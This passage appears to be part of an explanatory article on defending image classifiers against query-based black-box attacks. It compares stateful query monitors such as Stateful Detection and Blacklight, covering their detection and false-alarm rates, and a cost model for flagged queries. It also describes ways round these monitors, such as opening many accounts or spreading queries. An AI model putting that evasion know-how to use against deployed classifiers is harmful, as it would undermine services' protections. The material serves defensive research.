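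The same error rate would also affect AHA. If 30% of its queries appeared to succeed in the flat-boundary model, a quarter of those successes would be false, and each false success would move the current point out of the adversarial region. Wrong answers would also weaken the memory, so the mean would settle at 0.36 standard deviations along the normal instead of 0.50.

A batch estimate of the normal is less sensitive to wrong answers because they partly cancel out. At a 10% error rate, its cosine similarity to the true normal falls by a fifth. *PopSkipJump* was designed for classifiers with random outputs, so a defender cannot assume that randomness alone will stop an attack.

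Random changes can also disrupt how an attack sets its step size. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested a Boundary Attack that randomly shifted the brightness of every image it submitted. The shifts distorted the attack's estimate of the boundary near its current point, so it shortened its steps too far and stopped making progress. Its success rate fell from 100% to 2%. The attacker made these changes in a failed attempt to disguise the queries, but random changes made by a defender could disrupt the step size in the same way.

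### Monitoring each user

The defences described so far treat each image separately, but a query monitor compares each new query with earlier ones to detect the many near-identical images that an attack submits. In tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

Stateful Detection, the monitor proposed by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, stores each user's queries separately. A neural network converts each submitted image into 256 numbers and is trained to produce similar numbers for images that look alike, even after a shift or rotation. The monitor raises an alarm if a new query's average distance to the 50 most similar stored images falls below a threshold, and the operator can then cancel the account.

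The developers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if one user submitted the whole set in random order. At that rate, an honest user who submits many images would trigger a false alarm about once per 1,000 images, which is a problem if each alarm closes an account. The developers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

On average, the Boundary Attack made 14,720 queries per image and triggered 288 alarms. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the monitor can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, because it clears the user's stored images after each alarm and needs 50 stored images before it can check another. The maximum for 14,720 queries is therefore 288 alarms, so the monitor detected the attack at practically every opportunity.

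The attack would still succeed if the attacker could open about 288 accounts. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts, for example whether the service requires a valid credit card or phone number.

### One store for all users

Blacklight avoids this dependence by comparing each query with those of every user. It stores a fingerprint instead of the image:

1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50 levels.
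2. Write them as one long list and cut it into overlapping windows of 20 values, or 50 for ImageNet.
3. Turn each window into a hash, a code that cannot practically be reversed, using a secret random value.
4. Keep 50 of the hashes.

Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and the operator can clear the store once a day.

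On ImageNet, Blacklight detected HopSkipJumpAttack after 7 queries on average and the Boundary Attack after 48. It recognised 98% of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries and 95% of the Boundary Attack's. When Blacklight rejected the queries it recognised, none of the five attacks tested succeeded within 100,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack is probably easier to detect because rounding removes the tiny changes it makes to probe the classifier, leaving identical images with identical fingerprints. The test did not include AHA, whose steps are more like the Boundary Attack's.

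Li, Shan and colleagues also compared the two monitors on CIFAR-10. Stateful Detection flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against it. Because it clears its store after each alarm, it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, or about 2%. The low detection rate therefore reflects this clearing, not a failure to recognise similar images. The comparison also assumes that the attacker can continue freely from other accounts, whereas Stateful Detection relies on accounts being costly.

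A shared store can raise false alarms, because two honest users who submit the same popular picture produce matching fingerprints. Blacklight's false-alarm rate of under 0.1% comes from standard test sets, which contain few such repeats. But rejecting one query does much less harm than closing an account, which is one reason the developers chose to reject queries.

### Harmless images that look alike

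Video frames are a harder test because a fixed camera produces long runs of similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. The monitor first groups similar queries. Once a group has 15 members, the monitor checks the score the model gave each image for the label of the group's first image. The defender can see these scores even if users receive only labels.

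In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so successive scores tend to be related. The monitor checks for this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, and raises an alarm if the result would be unlikely for unrelated scores. The table shows how many of 100 ImageNet sequences of 50 queries each triggered an alarm.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | New monitor |
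|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

After tuning, Blacklight raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off formally and derives upper limits on the detection rate.

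The new monitor's perfect result may be optimistic. Lee and colleagues assume that the scores of harmless video frames are unrelated over time, but a person walking slowly past a camera could make the scores change gradually. They also used camera stills to choose the settings for the first check. In a separate test with mixed traffic, they report a "false positive rate" of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight. These figures are the share of alarms triggered by harmless queries, so they are not comparable with Blacklight's 0.1%, the share of harmless queries that triggered alarms.

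Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, instead detect attacks by how their queries are related. Their monitor links each query to the most similar earlier one, so the queries in an attack form a growing tree, while unrelated images do not. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.04% and assume that attackers can change accounts at almost no cost. Researchers have reported that some attacks escape earlier monitors, including Blacklight.

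Monitoring cannot detect a transfer attack that the attacker prepares entirely on a surrogate model, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined their monitoring with ensemble adversarial training. Monitoring can also detect an attack too late. Lee and colleagues needed 45 queries on average to recognise one on ImageNet, and the fastest untargeted attacks can succeed in fewer.

### When a wrong answer has a price

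Many classifiers exist to block something, such as malware or offensive pictures. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is then a poor measure of an attack's cost. They call a query flagged if the classifier gives it a forbidden label. An ordinary upload costs the user almost nothing, but a flagged one can lead to a suspended account. They define the cost as

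cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts only the flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the much larger penalty.

Both counts come from untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, which succeed when the model assigns an image any label other than its original one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a perturbation with an L2 norm of 10 or an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

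| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) |

These shares follow from how the attacks search. Probes around a boundary point fall on either side about equally often, so roughly half are flagged. In a boundary walk, most moves fail, and every failed move is flagged. AHA would probably have a high share of flagged queries too, since fewer than 30% of its queries succeeded in the ImageNet tests.

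Penalties for flagged queries can cost an attacker far more than the queries themselves. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's 1,752 queries cost $2.63. If each flagged query also cost the attacker $1, the total would be about $956. The Boundary Attack made 2.6 times as many queries as HopSkipJumpAttack for the same L2 norm, but four times as many flagged ones.

A defender can therefore limit flagged queries much more strictly than total queries. An honest user may upload 1,000 holiday photographs, but few of them should receive a forbidden label. A limit of 100 flagged images per account would interrupt every attack in the table before its median finishing point. The limit cannot be zero, because classifiers sometimes flag harmless pictures. An attacker can also still spread the queries across several accounts.

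This approach does not help a general image-labelling service, where no label is forbidden. For other services the penalty varies and is hard to estimate, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report both counts and let each defender apply the relevant penalty.
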